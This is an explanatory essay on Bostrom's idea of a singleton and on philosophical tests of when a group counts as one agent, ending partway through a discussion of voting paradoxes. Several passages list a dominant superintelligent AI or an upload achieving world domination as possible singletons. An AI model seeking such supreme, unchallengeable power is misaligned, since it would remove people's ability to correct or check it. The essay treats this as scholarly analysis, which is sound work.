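# Singleton or many agents: can a world republic or a coordinated group count as one decision-maker?

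## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member, and applied it to possible futures of humanity. Today's world is not a singleton because it has many sovereign states and no authority above them that can make them all comply. It is a multipolar order, which means it has two or more independent decision-makers at the highest level.

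A dictator or a machine at the top would clearly count as one decision-maker. But Bostrom says a singleton could also be a democratic world republic (one representative government over all people, under a constitution and law), a stable alliance of powers, or even a moral code that everybody follows. Many people make the decisions under these arrangements, so whether they are singletons depends on when many agents count as one. Bostrom's writings only partly answer that question.

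### The definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, names two of the powers that the agency at the top would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton must have both powers, but it may leave them largely unused. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any human, that merely enforces a few background conditions such as basic security. People living under it would hardly notice it from day to day. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes a singleton that interferes similarly little. It can tolerate novelty and experiment because it can still step in later if a development threatens its constitution. A world government that taxed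 lightly and legislated little could still be a singleton, as long as nobody could stop it from doing more when it had to.

An agent forms aims and a picture of the world, and acts on them. It need not be conscious. Bostrom observes that people generally take corporations and states to have no consciousness beyond that of their members, yet he still treats them as able to decide, compete and make treaties. His definition uses "agency" in a sense at least this broad, and some of his examples require a much broader one.

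An agency at the "highest level" has no rival inside it and nothing independent of it within reach. Provinces, firms and families may all make decisions inside a singleton, provided that none of them rivals the authority at the top. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Such a colony could arm itself, claim territory or refuse a treaty, and the government on Earth, like a large state now, would have no higher authority to appeal to. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

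A world government could therefore stop being a singleton, without any change to the government's constitution, if a settlement on Mars became independent. If the settlement stayed under its authority, the government would still be a singleton, spread over two planets.

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

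The concept does not imply approval, since Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He warns that a bad one would be dangerous because it would have no neighbours. A badly governed state today has neighbours that may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers.

### From a dictator to a moral code

The examples of a singleton in Bostrom's papers differ in who makes the decisions and in the conditions he says each must meet to qualify.

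| Candidate | Who or what decides | Condition that Bostrom attaches |
|---|---|---|
| World republic | The inhabitants or their elected representatives | None beyond the definition |
| World dictatorship | The ruler | None beyond the definition |
| Superintelligent machine | The machine | No other entity can threaten its existence or thwart its plans |
| "Transcending upload" | One human mind, moved to a computer and enhanced to superintelligence | It achieves world domination |
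| Stable alliance of leading powers | The allies together | It has no outside competitors, and no internal challenge to its constitution can arise |
| Converged values | All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures | They come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Everybody who follows the code | The code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society |

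Bostrom mentions the world republic first in his 2005 note and explains it least. He writes that it "could be" a kind of singleton. He is right to hedge, because a republic too weak to collect taxes or put down a secession would lack the powers he has just listed. He does not discuss how its voters and representatives would reach consistent decisions. He seems to assume that a working democratic state is one decision-maker, and that a larger one would be too.

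Bostrom supposes that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might evolve towards the same basic values. He says that those values, together with everybody who holds them, would then be an "agency" in his broad sense. This is a surprising use of the word, because such a group has no government, no assembly and no procedure for deciding what to do next. People who share their fundamental values can still disagree about the facts, or each wait for somebody else to act. The claim also depends on what "the same" means. Two parents who both care above all for their own children have the same value in one sense, but they may compete for a single place at a school.

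A moral code could become universal without a central body to impose it. Suppose the code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. While followers are few, an outsider loses little by ignoring it. Once enough people have joined, and provided that monitoring and enforcement are feasible, an outsider does better by joining than by going without the majority's favours. Self-interest could then bring in everyone else. Bostrom adds a further condition for a singleton, given in the table. A code that required only kindness to fellow followers might spread this way and enforce itself, but it would not make the world a singleton, because it would leave open who should disarm first or who may settle which planet.

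None of these orders has to be uniform inside. According to the 2005 note, a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does. The 2004 paper makes one exception, which Bostrom calls trivial: the singleton must have some mechanism or decision procedure that enables it to solve its internal coordination problems. This may be trivial for a dictatorship, but it is most of the difficulty for a republic, an alliance or a moral code, because only the procedure by which the parts settle what the whole will do distinguishes such a singleton from a crowd.

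### What a singleton is able to solve

Bostrom uses "coordination problem" to mean a situation in which parties who decide separately end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. The best-known kind is the tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by taking more of a shared resource, but all lose when everyone does. In overfishing, for example, a boat's owner keeps the extra catch, while the damage to the fish stock affects everyone.

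In *Superintelligence*, a book about the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence, Bostrom (2014) uses two nuclear rivals to show why such problems persist. Both would be better off if both gave up their bombs, but each fears that the other will cheat. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each rival values mutual disarmament at 3, mutual armament at 1, having the only bombs at 4, and being the only one without bombs at 0. Each rival then does better by keeping its weapons, whatever the other does. Mutual armament is therefore an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing alone. But it is not Pareto efficient, because an outcome is Pareto efficient only if nobody can be made better off without making somebody worse off, and both rivals would prefer 3 to 1.

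Inspectors and penalties can change those numbers, but they cost money, and a state may suspect the inspectors of spying. Even when nobody is worried about cheating, the parties may fail to agree on how to divide the gain. Bostrom gives the example of a deal that would earn two people a dollar to share. Each feels entitled to sixty cents and won't accept less, so they make no deal and get nothing.

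Bostrom has larger global problems in mind. His 2005 list includes arms races that could end in extinction, a race to colonise space that would use up resources nobody yet owns, extreme inequality after one party gains a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that push life in directions nobody would choose. He thinks a world with many independent agencies at the top may be unable to solve these problems, whereas a singleton could. He groups dictators, republics and moral codes under one word because of this ability, since a species that can solve such problems may develop very differently in the long run from one that cannot.

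### How the wording changed

Bostrom's formulations over a dozen years are close to one another, but they are not equivalent.

The earliest formulation, in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), describes an organisation with "only one independent agent" at the highest level. Bostrom was arguing that only such an order could keep evolution on a course people value. His 2004 paper instead uses "only one independent decision-making power", which may or may not be a world government. Both phrases refer to the number of decision-makers at the top. The 2002 paper adds that a singleton can contain a diverse ecology of independent groups and individuals. These are independent in running their own affairs, but they are not the top agency's equals.

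The 2004 paper also describes how a singleton would lack external competitors and have a decision mechanism integrated enough to solve internal coordination problems. This is the closest Bostrom comes to stating how unified the parts must be, and he defines sufficient integration by whether those problems get solved.

In the 2005 note, Bostrom now calls the problems "global". This is a smaller change than it seems, because if a world order includes everybody within reach, any problem among its inhabitants is a problem inside the singleton. He describes the ability to solve global coordination problems as the "one essential property" that all possible singletons share. That claim is weaker than a definition, because some orders that are not singletons might have the ability too.

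*Superintelligence* closes this gap, at least in its wording. Bostrom first repeats the definition of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. Five pages later, he lists as examples a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement, and an alien overlord. Their defining characteristic is that each is "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". The ability to solve these problems is now part of what "singleton" means, but Bostrom does not say what the term "agency" adds. If anything that solves the problems is thereby an agency, the term adds nothing, and the definition is open to the complaint that it is too broad. If the term does add something, a world might solve every major global coordination problem and still not be a singleton.

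A later chapter of the book defines the term differently, in a passage on what Bostrom calls a wise singleton. He asks how capable a civilisation must be before its long-term success is nearly assured. A set of capabilities exceeds his threshold if a patient system, alert to the risks of extinction and facing no intelligent opposition, could use them to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. He describes a singleton here as "a sufficiently internally coordinated political structure with no external opponents". This version replaces "agency" with "political structure" and makes internal coordination a matter of degree. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, shortens the definition to being internally coordinated and having no opponents. This omits "sufficiently", which is important because no large society is perfectly coordinated.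 Bostrom sets no figure for how much coordination is sufficient, and the passage suggests only that it must be enough to carry a very long project through.

### Power, coordination and coherence

These formulations contain three different conditions. The first is supreme power, which means that the agency has no rival and can prevent one from arising. The second is the ability to coordinate, which means solving problems that separate deciders would leave unsolved. The third is coherence, which means behaving, as seen from outside, like one agent with one set of aims. A competent dictator with no rivals meets all three, but a republic or an alliance may meet some but not others.

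A group can hold supreme power but lack coordination. Bostrom imagines a hundred conspirators who are in a position to seize control. A majority of sixty could take power and disenfranchise the other forty, but then thirty-five of the sixty could do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Each of the original hundred may foresee this and so have good reason to uphold the existing norms and leave the power unused. No outsider could resist the group, yet it may be unable to act as a group. Bostrom notes that an AI system that constitutes "a single unified agent" would not have this problem, which shows that he thinks a powerful group can lack unity.

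Supreme power is relative to opponents, so a group with no superior or rival can still be too weak to secure its own future. On Bostrom's chart of how a wise singleton might fare, a small population with no enemies can die out through bad luck.

A government could also have one of the two powers in the 2005 note without the other. Bostrom suggests that the United States might have created a singleton after 1945 by using its nuclear monopoly to bargain for a strong international government, a United Nations without vetoes that held the only nuclear weapons and had a mandate to stop any country from building its own. The American government tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have placed uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could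 easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he refused. The stronger government Bostrom describes would have been well placed to suppress military challengers, but it is unclear whether it could also have levied taxes or redrawn borders, since his sketch includes neither.

States could also coordinate without a supreme power. A group of them might keep the peace and share their fisheries for decades because each gains from the arrangement, even though no body could discipline a member that left. Bostrom thinks a singleton could arise by treaty if the treaty resolved all important global coordination problems. But where the vital security of rival states is at stake and the threat of withdrawal does not deter cheating, he expects the treaty to need an enforcement agency strong enough to act against its own signatories. He says this agency would in effect have to be a singleton.

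The plainest statement of the coherence requirement is in an entry that Pablo, a reader of Bostrom, created for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. It says that humanity would be a singleton if it were to "behave roughly like a coherent agent". The entry cites *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and page 83 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but that page requires the ability to solve all major global coordination problems and does not use the word "coherent". Bostrom's 2005 note does give the entry's wording some support, since the moral code it describes must lead to "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior", which is more than avoiding conflict. A person or a well-run firm can meet this condition without having supreme power over anything, while a world whose members had stopped fighting and overfishing might have no goal that belonged to the whole.

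Economists and decision theorists have a strict way of describing a coherent agent. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much the agent values it. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs the utility U of each outcome w by the probability P that it will come about if the agent takes action a, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

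EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Bostrom uses utility functions in *Superintelligence* when he discusses how to give a machine its goals, but his definition of a singleton does not require one. He also notes that people and human organisations often do not maximise anything. They settle for what is adequate, refuse certain acts whatever the consequences, or play a social role. A world republic, one of his first examples of a singleton, would presumably do the same, so it would probably not count as one if coherence required a strict utility function.

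Bostrom is therefore using a looser standard, and his examples differ widely in how far their members share goals. At one extreme is what he calls a superorganism, a group of agents who are all fully committed to a common goal. His example is a clan of copies of a single digital mind, ready to sacrifice themselves for the clan as cells do for a body. He thinks that organisations with such members could grow larger than human ones and make a singleton easier to form. At the other extreme is the liberal democratic state of the 2005 note, whose citizens continue to want different things after every election.

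## When does a group count as one agent?

Bostrom counts a liberal democratic state as one decision-maker even though its citizens want different things, but he gives no test for telling such a state from a crowd. Philosophers of group agency have proposed several tests. They were thinking of firms, committees and people walking together, not world orders, but most of their tests could apply to a group of any size.

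Two small cases help to compare the tests. In a shipping firm, five directors vote on which routes to run, and the staff carry out their decisions. In the grain market of a large town, hundreds of farmers, millers and bakers trade as they please, and nobody manages the whole. When grain is scarce, its price rises, so bakers use less and farmers further away send more. Most people would probably call the firm an agent but not the market. A good test should explain why they are right or show that they are wrong.

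### Beliefs, aims and the capacity to act on them

Later writers most often start from the test that Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed in their book *Group Agency* (2011). In *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2016) explains that under this test, something is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions. It must have representational states (beliefs about how things are), motivational states (desires or preferences about how things should be), and the ability to process these states and act on them. The conditions are functional, meaning that they concern what the states do rather than what they consist of. A committee therefore has beliefs and desires in this sense if its minutes and budget steer its conduct the way beliefs and desires steer a person's.

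A very simple system can count as an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot that sets bottles and cups upright on a table. It scans the table, registers that a bottle is lying on its side, and adjusts its movements to the bottle's size and position. Pettit thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it has something like a goal when it turns to follow the sun, because it copes with hardly any variation in its circumstances. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal when the situation changes in ways that call for different behaviour.

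An agent also has to be at least roughly rational in normal conditions. Its beliefs must reliably fit the evidence, and its actions must reliably serve its desires given those beliefs. The robot may misjudge a bottle in bad light or knock a cup off the edge and still be an agent. A group must also have a settled basis for revising its attitudes as circumstances change, and this basis must survive changes of personnel, so a firm that stopped honoring its contracts whenever a director retired would not qualify.

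People can act together without counting as one agent. In one of Pettit's examples, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can reach the child alone, so they form a chain and pull the child out. They share a purpose and achieve it, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. An observer could only guess what such helpful people would have worked out. The rescuers had a plan only for this rescue, whereas a church or a firm has procedures for deciding what to do in situations that nobody foresaw.

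States that joined forces once, to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid, would be like the rescuers. By this standard, their success would not make the world one agent, even temporarily. They would need a standing procedure that also covered the next danger. This fits Bostrom's 2004 requirement that a singleton have a decision mechanism.

Ant colonies and beehives are group agents in Pettit's view, although their members respond more or less mechanically. He thinks human beings can form a group agent only by intentionally going along with what the group requires of them and accepting that others do the same. Members must at least foresee that they are contributing to what the group does, but they need not be willing. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still counts. A world state could therefore be one agent even if most of its inhabitants wished it did not exist.

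In the simplest arrangement, the members go along with what a spokesperson says. Pettit takes this model from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The spokesperson sets the group's aims rather than reporting them, because the members act on what the spokesperson announces. Pettit concedes that such a body may just be one individual with many helpers, so a world dictatorship could have a single agent at the top without being a group agent. Without a dictator, the members have to construct a common voice, and simple majority voting is not enough because the majority's answers to connected questions can contradict one another.

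A group with such a voice can also commit itself. A person who fails to do what she said she intended can say that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A group can't use the first excuse, because its voice created the intention. It can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind when the reward for being trusted is large enough. Pettit treats this capacity as part of what comes with group agency, not as a further condition of it. A singleton would have no equals to make treaties with, but it might still need to make credible promises to its own provinces.

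Peter French had proposed a more structural test in 1979, when he argued that corporations can bear moral responsibility. He held that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart of positions and levels of authority and a set of rules for recognising when a decision by individuals is also the corporation's decision. When a manager signs a lease in the way the rules prescribe, the corporation has leased a building, whereas signing a birthday card is only the manager's own act.

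Pettit notes that French's structure corresponds broadly to what he and List call a group's organisational structure. It is attractive because an outsider can look for it in a company's statutes. But a group can have a formal structure that does not work in practice. A company whose departments pursue contradictory policies for years still has one, and so does a government that has lost control of half its territory. French also needs to separate organised bodies from mere aggregates such as crowds, but organisation comes in degrees, since even a queue has rules and a mob may have leaders.

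### Agents larger or smaller than a person

Carol Rovane's test is more demanding about reasons than functional accounts are. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) objects that those accounts describe only what a thing is disposed to do, whereas an agent also has commitments, which are standards it may fail to meet. A person has a commitment if she thinks she ought to live up to it and criticises herself when she doesn't, even if she seldom succeeds.

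In her account, something is an agent because it is committed to overall rational unity. An agent ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what its attitudes imply, and have transitive preferences, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. By trying to meet these requirements, it works out what it would be best to do, all things considered, and then does it.

In a judgment made "all things considered," the "all" could cover one person's thoughts, but biology does not settle whether it does. People acquire rational unity by taking up projects that require it. A career may require unity across most of a life, while other projects require it across many lives or only within part of one. Rovane holds that wherever there is a commitment to unity, there is an agent of that size, so an agent can be made up of several humans or be one of several within a single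 human.

Her main example is a philosophy department that has to set the requirements for its doctoral degree. The members could argue and then vote, but if a student asked why a course was compulsory, they could only honestly answer that the vote had gone that way. A department that wants a coherent curriculum can instead pool all its members' relevant thoughts and work out what would be best in light of them. It can then give the student reasons for requiring the course, even if no single professor has worked through all the reasoning.

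Rovane accepts a strange consequence of this. When a professor helps her department deliberate, the thoughts she has in doing so belong to the department's point of view. Her thoughts about her marriage or her own research belong to a different point of view, that of an agent somewhat smaller than a human being. Rovane calls this rational fragmentation and does not consider it a defect, because each agent may be perfectly rational.

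Christine Korsgaard, whose view of agency is otherwise close to Rovane's, thinks that each human being must be a single agent because a human being has only one body to act with. Rovane answers with a case that Thomas Nagel discussed, in which surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of patients' brains. Outside special experiments, these patients soon move normally again, and their effort to coordinate seems automatic. Other animals also coordinate their bodies, though they cannot deliberate about what is best. Rovane concludes that bodily coordination is different from rational unity. If she is right, smooth coordination among a planet's ports, power grids and payment systems would not show that the planet was one agent.

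Rovane thinks one kind of group could be an agent while leaving its members whole, namely the political community that Jean-Jacques Rousseau described in *The Social Contract*. This community exists only to protect its citizens' life and liberty. Each citizen supports it as the best means to their own ends, so nobody has to deliberate on behalf of a project they don't share. But Rovane is not certain that such a community is possible. She also suspects that its "general will" might be a set of principles that all citizens have reason to accept, in which case it would not be an agent. The same doubt applies to a world republic that only protected its citizens, and to Bostrom's moral code, which consists of principles.

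It is hard to tell from outside whether a group has the commitment to unity that Rovane's test requires. The best available evidence is self-criticism. A government that discovers that two of its policies defeat each other shows some commitment to unity if it treats this as a mistake to correct, but little if its officials only point out that different majorities passed them.

### Joint commitments and interlocking plans

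Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman start with smaller cases, such as two people taking a walk together, and try to explain what makes this a joint activity and how it differs from two strangers walking side by side. They disagree about what the participants owe one another.

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, argues that two people walking together have a joint commitment, which is more than a pair of personal decisions. Someone who decides alone to go for a walk can drop the idea alone, but a party to a joint commitment needs the others' agreement to leave early. Gilbert thinks this explains why the walkers have obligations to each other, and how the collective goal can be enough to motivate them even when their personal goals conflict with it. This is useful to anyone who thinks of the world as one agent, because it means the parties don't have to want the same things.

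Bratman's account uses fewer basic concepts. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that people's ability to make plans and keep to them over time is, with certain additions, sufficient for acting together. The main addition is that the plans interlock. In Kirk Ludwig's summary in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, each party intends that they act together, and that they do so because of, and by way of, each party's intention. Their detailed plans must also mesh. Two people may both intend that they paint a house together, but their plans do not mesh if one insists on red all over and the other on blue. The parties adjust to each other as the work goes on, and each one's intention depends on the other's intention continuing.

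The two accounts differ on what happens when one member wants to quit. Suppose Ned and Pam are climbing to the top together and Ned changes his mind. According to *Intuitions about joint commitment*, Gilbert relies on what it would be intuitively correct for Pam to say, and infers that Ned cannot cancel their shared intention by himself. Bratman answers that they no longer share an intention once Ned has changed his mind, even if Ned still has obligations to Pam.

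The difference is considerable for an alliance of great powers. On Gilbert's account, a member that walked out would still be bound by the alliance's commitment, and its former partners could hold it responsible. On Bratman's account, the shared intention would no longer exist. But even Gilbert's obligations would not meet Bostrom's requirement that no internal challenge to the alliance's constitution can arise, because a joint commitment makes such a challenge wrong but not impossible.

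Neither account is mainly about group agents. Bratman thinks that acting together does not generally create a group subject, though Rovane reads him as allowing for special cases. His account of acting together is also meant for small groups. Conscripts may contribute to a war without intending that "we" win it, and few taxpayers intend everything their government does. He therefore gives a further account of organised institutions in the chapter *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, where an institution's intentions are the outputs of its rules of procedure. Its members need not share those intentions, and the institution need not have a densely connected mind. This view is close to French's, and it allows that a state can intend to build a canal even if no group of citizens shares that intention.

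### The intentional stance and the observer's frame

For Daniel Dennett, a thing is roughly an agent if an observer can usefully predict and explain its behavior by assuming that it will act rationally on its beliefs and desires. He calls this method the intentional stance. An observer could also predict what a thing will do from its physics, or by assuming that it will work as its designer intended, but both methods are impractically laborious for a chess player. Her moves are far easier to predict by assuming that she wants to win, believes what the board shows, and will act rationally.

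The word "useful" matters here because some goal will fit anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and that a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. The paper also cites a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. If a system assigns zero reward to every state of the world, every course of action earns the same total, so whatever the system does is the best it could do. Behaviour alone can never rule this goal out, so an observer needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

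Abel and colleagues argue that the same holds for agency as a whole. They use a definition with four parts, and for each part they describe a choice that the observer has to make first:

- An agent has a boundary. A person with a stick may count as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model contains such a source depends on which variables the modeller put into it.
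- An agent has a goal, so the observer needs a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones.
- An agent adapts to its inputs. A machine with a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense, but the rule itself never changes, which is rigidity in another.

They call these choices, taken together, a reference frame. They conclude that something is or isn't an agent only relative to such a frame, and they describe the choices as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

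An observer may draw the boundary of a world government around its officials alone or around everyone it governs. If its subjects refuse to pay their taxes, that same refusal counts as resistance from the agent's surroundings under the first boundary and as conflict within the agent under the second.

Whether a group is one agent depends on the frame, but once an observer has fixed a boundary, a set of variables and the standards for goals and adaptation, the answer is a matter of fact. A train's speed likewise depends on a frame of reference and is a matter of fact once that frame is fixed. Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea could become a rule for choosing among frames by their power to predict or explain, although they do not defend any particular rule.

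Some of the relevant facts hardly depend on the observer. The rescuers on the beach had no procedure for deciding what to do with a raft, however one draws the boundary around them. If two people agree on all such facts about a group but dispute whether it is an agent, they disagree only about how to use the word. But if one expects the world's states to respond jointly to a new threat and the other expects them to act separately, their disagreement is factual, and one of them may turn out to be wrong.

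Bostrom's interest in global coordination further narrows the choice of frame. A suitable frame includes everyone within reach and counts a change of joint policy in response to a global danger as the relevant kind of adaptation. This will not settle every borderline case, but it excludes cases in which any pattern of events, peaceful or catastrophic, would count as what the world "wanted".

### Is a group agent only its members?

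An individualist thinks that only individual people are agents, and that sentences about group agents are shorthand for sentences about people. Kirk Ludwig has worked this view out in detail. "We carried the piano upstairs" seems to refer to a single thing that did the carrying. Ludwig takes it to mean that there was one event of which each of us was an agent. Institutions need a longer paraphrase. A company signs a contract when somebody with a certain role signs it, and people have roles because other people accept rules that assign them.

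Individualism is the simpler view, and in some cases it also predicts better. Suppose a director of the shipping firm wants to close a route because a rival has promised her a job. She votes that the ship is unsafe, although she believes it is sound, and two colleagues do the same for their own reasons. An observer who treats the firm as a sincere reasoner about safety will expect it to repair the ship, while one who has studied the directors' interests will expect it to close the route whatever the engineers report. When members vote strategically, the group's apparent beliefs may be a poor guide to what it will do next.

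Defenders of group agency concede part of this. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List writes that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, but he also holds that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups. He and Pettit deny that one can always infer a group's attitude on a question from its members' attitudes on that question. A group that keeps its judgments consistent may have to adopt one that most of its members reject. Two boards with the same mix of opinions among their directors may reach opposite decisions because one votes on the final question and the other on the reasons for it. A firm may also keep to a policy after every director who chose it has left.

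An individualist can answer that a full description of the members, their interests and their rules would predict everything the firm does. That seems correct, and List and Pettit need not deny it. The group's attitudes depend on both its members and its procedure, and a list of the members' opinions omits the procedure. Treating the group as one agent is a shorthand that helps most when the procedure is stable and the members mostly follow it, and least when they manipulate it.

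The dispute matters less for the singleton than it first appears. An individualist could drop the phrase "decision-making agency" but would still face the hard question of whether the people of the world stand in relations that reliably produce one policy on global matters.

### The firm and the market

The tests give the following verdicts on the two cases.

| Test | Shipping firm | Grain market |
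|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit's three conditions | Agent, if its decisions stay roughly consistent | Not an agent, though it adapts to change |
| French's decision structure | Agent | Not an agent |
| Rovane's rational unity | Agent only if the directors try to reach one reasoned view | Not an agent |
| Gilbert's joint commitment | The directors act together; the staff do so only if they share the commitment | No common action, except perhaps within a single deal |
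| Bratman's plans and procedures | The directors may share intentions; the firm has intentions through its procedures | No shared or institutional intention |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Agent | Borderline |
| Individualism | Shorthand for its members | Shorthand for the traders |

The table has no row for frame-dependence because that view alone doesn't determine whether a group counts as one agent. On that view, if two observers disagree about whether the market is one agent, it is because they chose different frames.

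The tests can disagree about the firm, which makes it a harder case than it looks. Suppose its software automatically blocks any order that contradicts an earlier one, and the directors neither know nor care why their decisions fit together. The firm could then meet List and Pettit's conditions, since the software is part of how it processes its attitudes, but it would fail Rovane's, because nobody in it is trying to achieve unity. The tests also differ over the staff. A deckhand who works only for his wages is a member on Pettit's account as long as he knowingly plays his part. It is less clear that he has joined any joint commitment to run a shipping line, and he need not intend that "we" run one.

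None of these accounts requires the firm to be conscious. The functional tests concern what its states do, French's concerns its rules, and Dennett's concerns how well an observer can predict it. Gilbert's and Bratman's accounts require minds, but only those of the individual members. Rovane is the most explicit about consciousness. The department's members have separate centres of consciousness, so they must talk to one another to deliberate, whereas a single person can deliberate silently. But she thinks both make the same kind of effort to reach a unified view.

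The market comes closest to being an agent under the intentional stance. The goal of matching the amount of grain on offer to the amount people will buy fits its behaviour much better than the goal of feeding the town. The market draws in grain whenever there is a shortage, but if the harvest fails across the region and a richer town offers twice the price, traders will send their grain away while their neighbours go hungry. But an economist can make the same prediction from supply and demand without mentioning beliefs or desires, so the intentional stance adds little.

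Two of Bostrom's candidates for a singleton, converged values and the self-enforcing moral code, are more like the market than the firm. People who share values or a moral code fail List and Pettit's test and French's unless they also have a way to decide what to do when something new happens. They pass Gilbert's test only if they have committed themselves jointly, not just individually. A world republic would have offices, rules and a recognised voice, so it would pass French's test. It would pass the stricter tests only if its many voters and representatives could produce consistent decisions.

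## Can a world republic reach decisions that fit together?

A world republic would settle many questions by voting, and the results of those votes can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a world council of three members has agreed to ban a new technology if, and only if, the technology is dangerous (p) and a ban on it is enforceable (q). Member A accepts both claims. B thinks the technology is dangerous but a ban would be unenforceable. C thinks a ban would be enforceable but the technology is harmless.

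| Member | Dangerous (p)? | Enforceable (q)? | Ban (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member reasons correctly from their own opinions. But if the council votes on all three questions, it will hold that the technology is dangerous, that a ban is enforceable, and that there should be no ban, which breaks its own rule. This happens because A and B accept p while A and C accept q, so only A belongs to both majorities.

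The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same pattern in courts. A majority of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and a majority that the defendant's conduct breached it, yet a majority may also find that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because a group must sometimes choose between following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent. In a worse case they describe, three workers who own a company will give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker accepts two of these claims and denies a different one. Every claim therefore has majority support, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice.

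Majority decisions can conflict even when the votes are held months apart. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) gives the example of a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending too. A majority may favour this as well, which would leave the party with a budget that doesn't add up, even though each member's own budget does. A world parliament that voted on thousands of measures over several decades would often face questions that its earlier votes had already partly answered.

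### Why a different voting rule does not help

An aggregation rule turns the members' votes, judgments or preferences into those of the group. Majority voting is one such rule, and List and Pettit proved that many others share its defect. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true, as the council must. It places three conditions on the rule:

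- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every combination of opinions the members might hold, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which opinions. If two members swapped all their opinions, the result would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If two votes out of three are enough to accept one claim, they are enough to accept any other.

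The group's judgments must also be rational, which means complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if the group accepts each proposition or its negation, consistent if it never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts every proposition at issue that follows from those it already accepts. No aggregation rule satisfies all these requirements.

The council's votes are enough to prove this for three members. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters counts. Two members support p, two support q, and two support the denial of "p and q", so the rule must accept all three propositions or none of them. If the council accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the denial of "p and q", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But "p and q" entails p, which the council has also rejected.

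The proof for larger odd numbers of members adds them in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both claims and the other rejects both, so the three totals stay equal. With an even number of members, equal numbers can accept "p and q" and its denial, and the rule must then accept both statements or neither.

The theorem shows that no such rule can guarantee consistent decisions. It does not imply that a republic would contradict itself often, because the proof needs only one unfavourable pattern of opinion. A parliament whose members mostly agreed might go for years without contradicting itself.

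Giving some members more weight than others does not help much either. Franz Dietrich and List proved a stronger theorem in 2007, described in a tutorial by Grossi, that does not require anonymity. It covers any set of questions with enough logical connections, including the council's. For such questions, only dictatorships combine universal domain, systematicity and rational group judgments.

### Three blocs and three policies

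The council's members disagree about facts, but people who agree on every fact may still want different things. Suppose three blocs with equal votes in a world parliament must choose whether to ban the technology, license it or leave it unregulated.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ban | License | Leave free |
| South | License | Leave free | Ban |
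| East | Leave free | Ban | License |

It makes sense for the East to rank licensing last if it expects the richer blocs to get all the licences. North and East prefer a ban to licensing, North and South prefer licensing to leaving the technology free, and South and East prefer leaving it free to a ban. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

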